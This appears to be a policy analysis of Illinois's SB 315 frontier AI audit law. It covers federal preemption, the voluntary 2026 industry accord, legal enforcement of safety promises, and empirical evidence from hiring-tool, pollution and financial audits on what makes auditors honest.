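By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI statutes, and no one appears to have sued over SB 315. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

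President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order on 11 December 2025. The order cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law could override a conflicting state law like Colorado's (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law. A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order, so the Illinois audit duty still stands.

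Political pressure may stop state bills anyway. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that a frontier AI bill was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. He told a panel in December that Utah lawmakers are considering whether to make audits mandatory (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

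The closest lawsuit concerned Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which has no frontier audit rule. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law compelled speech and regulated conduct outside Colorado, and the Justice Department joined with a separate discrimination claim, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Colorado replaced the law in May before any court ruled, so the case set no precedent.

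A developer could challenge the Illinois law with both of the arguments xAI made against Colorado's. The speech argument looks weaker in Illinois, because an audit report mostly concerns whether a company followed its own procedures, while xAI complained that Colorado would make it change what its chatbot says. The argument about conduct outside the state has some basis in the Illinois law's text. Section 18 covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in Illinois, but Section 10 has no such limit on the audit duty, though a court could infer one. In 2023, the US Supreme Court also refused to strike down a California pork law even though most of its effects fell on farmers in other states.

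Section 9 of the federal FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill targets. Illinois could argue that its audit duty isn't "new" because the governor signed SB 315 before the bill was introduced, but that argument would be hard to reconcile with the summary.

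Trahan has since changed her approach. On 19 November, after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, she published an outline under which the bill would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may advance the bill without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. She has not released the full revised text.

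Even this version might displace the Illinois audit rule. The July bill's audit rules are stricter in several ways, with daily penalties and licensed verifiers for the largest companies. If the final version keeps them, a court could decide that the Illinois rule is weaker. But the Illinois rule would still be more protective for companies that only it covers. The July bill exempts a company from the audit if it spent less than $1 billion on AI over three years, while Illinois requires an audit of a frontier developer with $600 million in yearly revenue, whatever it spends. Congress would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or their effects on each company.

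The technology industry wants one set of national rules, arguing that conflicting state rules are costly, especially for smaller businesses. This is a weak reason to override Illinois's audit requirement now, because no other state requires frontier audits and the Illinois duty applies only to large companies. The argument would be stronger if several states required separate audits with different methods. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed, but argued that its broad override of state laws made it harmful on balance. At the December panel, two of the three speakers doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

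### The White House accord and the pledges on embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to four things, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

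- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

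The accord's external check could be broader than the Illinois audit, which measures a developer largely against its own framework. The evaluator checks whether the company's controls work as intended, which could mean attacking them to see if they fail. But the company still decides what the controls are meant to do.

The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so nobody can enforce it as a law. The government doesn't appoint the auditor, and the accord doesn't set a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

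After the accord, the administration set up a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. The group's report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). The report could recommend turning the accord into law, but the group has no stated role in checking whether the companies keep their promises.

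Anthropic and OpenAI made a separate pledge earlier in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. An evaluator who is there all year could notice a skipped test in time for the developer to run it, whereas a yearly auditor might find out months after the model's release. But no statute gives the evaluators a right to stay. A company could restrict their access or end the arrangement after a disagreement, and they would have only the rights in their contracts. Evaluators who depend on a company for access may also become reluctant to criticise it.

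### When breaking a promise is illegal

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may still violate laws against deception. The FTC can act against a claim likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. In 2000, it sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop that had promised never to share customers' personal information and then tried to sell it. State attorneys general can enforce similar state laws, so a broken public promise could have dozens of enforcers, while the Illinois audit duty has one. The Los Angeles Times reports in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) that the White House's March 2026 proposals would leave states free to enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws against AI developers.

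Private customers may also be able to sue, because the Illinois Consumer Fraud Act allows suits by people who suffer actual damage from a deceptive practice. A customer that paid extra for an "independently audited" model might have a claim if no audit had taken place, but someone who only faced a higher risk of catastrophe would not.

Deception law works best against false claims about the present. Suppose a company announces in January 2027 that embedded evaluators can see all its safety tests, when it has already barred them from the biological ones. Enforcers would have a good case if the false statement mattered to customers. If the company instead gave full access in January and ended the programme in June, it could say it had honestly changed its plans. Enforcers would then have to show that it never intended to keep the promise, or that it left customers with a false impression afterwards.

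The accord's wording makes even a clear breach hard to prove. It calls for "robust" controls and an "independent" evaluator, but a company could hire a small firm for a narrow review and claim to have complied. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It would normally have to obtain an order and then seek penalties if the company broke it.

Securities law protects investors, who may learn more about a company's safety work than its customers do. Under SEC Rule 10b-5, a company may not make a materially false or misleading statement in connection with buying or selling securities, including shares in a private company. The SEC already applies securities law to claims about AI. In March 2024, two investment advisers agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

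A fraud case under Rule 10b-5 requires proof that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. Private investors must also show that they relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Courts often dismiss claims based on general phrases such as "committed to safety" because reasonable investors don't rely on them. A specific statement such as "An outside auditor tested our controls in 2027" would be much better evidence because it is either true or false.

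The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public for the first time, as Anthropic has registered to do. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The statement must have been false when the registration took effect, so a promise broken a year later wouldn't be enough by itself. The company can reduce or defeat the damages by showing that something else made the shares fall. If it skips a promised audit and its share price doesn't move, investors have little to claim, even if the audit would have found a serious danger to the public.

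## Evidence on which enforcement measures change behaviour

No audit under Illinois's SB 315 is due before 2028, so nobody yet knows how developers will respond to its penalties. The evidence on what works comes from other fields, mainly hiring software, factory pollution and financial auditing. That evidence is stronger for checking auditors' work than for any particular size of fine. But these fields all have many more companies than frontier AI does, and breaches in them are easier to observe.

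### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is one of the few AI audit laws with a record of enforcement. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions must get an independent bias audit every year, post the results and tell candidates about the tool (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

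The maximum fine is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation, so a full year of use could cost an employer $546,500. That is more than half the Illinois maximum for a first missed audit, and most employers are far smaller than a large AI developer.

Few employers posted audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every public audit they could find up to early November 2024, which came to 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use hiring software.

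Neither study measured how many employers broke the law, because a missing audit doesn't prove a breach. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. Under the city's rules, that phrase means roughly that the tool's score is the only criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a person's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as an interview doesn't need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the definition, and outsiders can't see how recruiters use the score. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, some employers claim their tools don't meet the definition.

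A student who found no audit therefore couldn't tell whether the employer had broken the law, used a tool the law doesn't cover, or used no tool at all. The audits that employers posted may also be unrepresentative. Nearly all the audits in *Null Compliance* reported ratios above 0.8, but an employer with a worse result could have stopped using the tool or decided it didn't need to post the audit.

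Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid AI hiring tools altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing it. This isn't the effect an audit law is meant to have, and the report doesn't show how common it was.

The New York State Comptroller, the state's auditor, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. In the review, published in December 2025, the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city agency had trouble identifying breaches, particularly when employers didn't disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduced. AI Audits USA, a website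 about these audits, reports that the agency examined 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches at the same companies.

If all 17 breaches were real, the agency caught about 6% of them. At that rate, an employer that used an unaudited tool for a year would face an expected fine of about $32,000, even if the city always imposed the maximum. The expected fine would be even lower for an employer that the agency never examined. The comptroller identified only potential breaches, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that the city's main problem was detection.

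The city relied on complaints to find breaches, which suited this law poorly because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the project behind the 391-employer study, concluded that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the required notices and audits. Complaints may also have been misdirected. N'dure, writing for the employment site Employsome, describes a test in which most calls to the city's 311 hotline about these tools were mishandled.

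This evidence is relevant to the Illinois duty to publish an audit report and the penalty for failing to do so. Illinois should find missing audits much more easily than New York City did. Its law covers a handful of companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Coverage depends on revenue and computing power, and a company that sells a well-known frontier model can't plausibly claim that the law doesn't apply to it.

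Illinois is less able than New York City to judge the audits it receives. The New York City audit has a formula, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules still let auditors decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Illinois gives its auditors no formula. Two developers could both publish reports stating that they "substantially complied" after audits of very different quality, and counting the reports would show full compliance.

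### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make auditors honest comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change how some factories got their auditors, and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

The ordinary system was similar to the one in Illinois. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire and pay a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured the pollution and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. The penalties were harsher than those in Illinois, at least on paper. A factory that didn't submit a report could lose its water and electricity or have to close, and an auditor caught filing inaccurate reports could lose its certification.

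Even so, about 30% of the factories in the trial submitted no report in a typical year, in some cases because they disputed that the rule applied to them. Many of the submitted reports were unreliable. Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

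The trial covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the ordinary system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
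4. In the second year, they paid auditors between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers' readings.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some of the factories that had kept the ordinary system. This let the researchers measure how often auditors reported that a factory was within a pollution limit when it wasn't.

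| Result | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come simply from choosing better auditors.

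About six months after the last audits, pollution readings were also lower at the factories in the reformed system than in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The difference was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. Part of it was due to a few extremely high readings in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

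The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because of how the regulator used its penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at up to 1.5 times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities less than 10% of the time. At more than ten times the limit, it did so more than 70% of the time. Factories seem to have cut pollution mainly when an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

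The trial can't show how much each reform contributed, because every factory in the reformed group received all of them. The sample was too small to test each reform separately, and some would probably fail alone. For example, an auditor that received a higher fee but faced no checks could keep the extra money and still invent the readings.

Two findings give some indication of the separate effects. When incentive pay began, a year after the other changes, the pollution that auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing, so something else that changed at the start of the second year could have caused the rise. Auditors also became more accurate at factories in the ordinary system after the engineers had recently checked one of their clients there. Duflo and colleagues treat this as tentative evidence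 that the risk of a check has an effect of its own.

The trial is most relevant to the Illinois rules for choosing and paying auditors. The Illinois General Assembly banned fees that depend on the audit's results, which removes one of the incentives that probably corrupted audits in Gujarat. But the developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Illinois also has no routine repeat checks, the measure in the Gujarat trial that could catch an auditor inventing a result.

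Repeat checks would be harder to use for AI than for pollution, because two competent AI auditors could honestly disagree about whether a deviation is "material", while repeat measurements of the same chimney with the same equipment should give similar readings. A bonus for agreeing with the second auditor might then reward conformity more than accuracy. The state could reduce this problem by repeating only narrow factual checks, such as whether staff ran a particular test or how many transfers of model weights had the required approvals.

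The small number of developers also weakens random checks. In Gujarat, an auditor that falsified one reading at each of ten factories would have had about an 11% chance of avoiding every check, if each reading had an independent 20% chance of being rechecked. If an AI auditor had one client and the state rechecked 20% of audits, a false report would avoid a recheck 80% of the time. Illinois would do better to recheck several findings in every audit.

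A similar trial would also be almost impossible to run in a small industry. If there were six large developers, researchers could choose which three to put under the reform in only 20 ways. Even the most favourable result, with all three doing better than the other three, would have a 5% chance of occurring if the reform had no effect.

### Inspections of financial auditors

Government inspectors can check an auditor's work even when the audited company chooses the auditor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002, inspects the largest auditors of listed companies every year and smaller ones at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether the firm did enough work to support its conclusions.

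Some foreign governments refused to let the inspectors in, and this dispute led to the threatened trading ban on Chinese companies. The refusals allowed Phillip Lamoreaux, in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), to compare foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it couldn't. All of them audited companies listed in the United States. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might not survive the next year and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. These differences weren't there before inspections began.

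Countries weren't randomly assigned to admit or block inspectors. The two groups differ, and other changes in law or business could have affected them differently. More warnings also aren't always better, since a nervous auditor might issue one to a healthy company. But the three measures point in the same direction, and the groups showed no earlier difference, which makes it more plausible that inspection had an effect.

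Other researchers studied how investors responded to the new regime. Companies came under it at different times, depending on their financial year, their auditor and the rollout of inspections, so the researchers could compare them. After the regime began, investors responded more strongly to earnings news, and trading around annual reports increased. This suggests that investors found the accounts more credible, although these responses don't directly measure whether the accounts were more accurate.

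Inspection may also improve audits by driving weak auditors out. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing listed companies after the reforms of 2002. The firms that left had worse records than those that stayed, and their former clients became more likely to receive a warning from the next auditor that they might not survive. But Congress introduced other audit rules at the same time, so inspections may not explain all of the departures.

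The research is relevant to SB 315, which does not assign any public body to inspect the auditors. The FTC-ordered assessments of Facebook and Twitter had already shown how much a private assessor can miss. An inspector for AI audits could ask for the evidence behind each conclusion and compare how different firms handled the same problem.

It would be harder to tell whether those inspections worked than it is in accounting, which has long-established standards and where researchers can check an auditor's warning against what later happens to the company. An AI auditor might correctly warn that a developer's safeguards are weak, yet no catastrophe follows because nobody exploits the weakness. A careless auditor could miss such weaknesses for years for the same reason, without being found out. The departure of 600 firms was tolerable in a market with many others, but Illinois may struggle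 to find even a few competent AI auditors. If an inspector drove away half of them, some developers could have nobody to hire.

### Larger penalties or more frequent checks

*Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (2012), by the economist Lana Friesen, reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to comply with a rule under varying fines and chances of punishment. Raising the fine deterred breaches more than raising the chance of punishment, when both changes increased the expected penalty by the same amount. Under the simple deterrence condition given earlier, the two changes would have the same effect.

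Research on ordinary crime usually finds the opposite, that a higher chance of getting caught deters better than a harsher sentence. The laboratory result may not apply to a company, since the participants risked small sums and knew the exact odds of being caught. A developer would have to guess how likely the attorney general is to discover a deleted log. It might also give little weight to a large fine that nobody has ever had to pay.

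Evidence from hospitals in Buenos Aires suggests that the effects of checks and penalties depend on each other. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky (2003) studied the prices that the city's public hospitals paid for basic supplies during a crackdown on corruption in 1996 and 1997. Prices fell by about 15% in the first nine months, when checks were most intense, and then rose again but stayed about 10% below their level before the crackdown. In the later period, when checks continued but were less intense, hospitals that paid their purchasing officers more got lower prices. A well-paid officer has more to lose from dismissal, so high pay works somewhat like a large penalty.

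Duflo and colleagues cite this study as evidence that higher pay reduces corruption only when an audit is reasonably likely. That fits the Gujarat audit system, where the threat of losing certification had little effect until engineers started checking the readings. But pay is only a rough proxy for a fine, low prices are only indirect evidence of honesty, and the city didn't randomise either the pay or the checks.

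More checks don't always help much, though. The four economists behind the Gujarat audit trial also ran an experiment on government inspections there, described in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the inspection rate for half of 960 factories, choosing the extra inspections at random. Compliance increased only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the regulator's usual ones, which concentrated on factories it already suspected. The researchers estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

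For Illinois, this suggests combining a few random checks, which leave every auditor unsure whether it will be checked, with closer checks where there is already a reason for concern, such as an incident or an employee's complaint. The state would also need the complete report and some of the evidence behind it, because a heavily redacted report gives officials little basis for choosing what to examine.

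Whether a regulator imposes penalties can matter as much as the maximum penalty the law allows. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. They found that one additional fine cut violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year, mainly because other mills saw that the regulator was willing to act. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. The study was observational, so regulators may have imposed fines when mills were improving for other reasons.

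Every large developer would also hear about a first penalty under SB 315. It would show that the attorney general is willing to sue, but also how little the developer had to pay. In the earlier example, hiding a problem from the auditor avoided a delay worth $57 million, so a $3 million fine wouldn't make hiding it unprofitable even if the state were certain to find out. The checks in Gujarat worked on companies that stood to lose their electricity. More frequent checks on AI developers would probably achieve less unless the penalties were also much larger.
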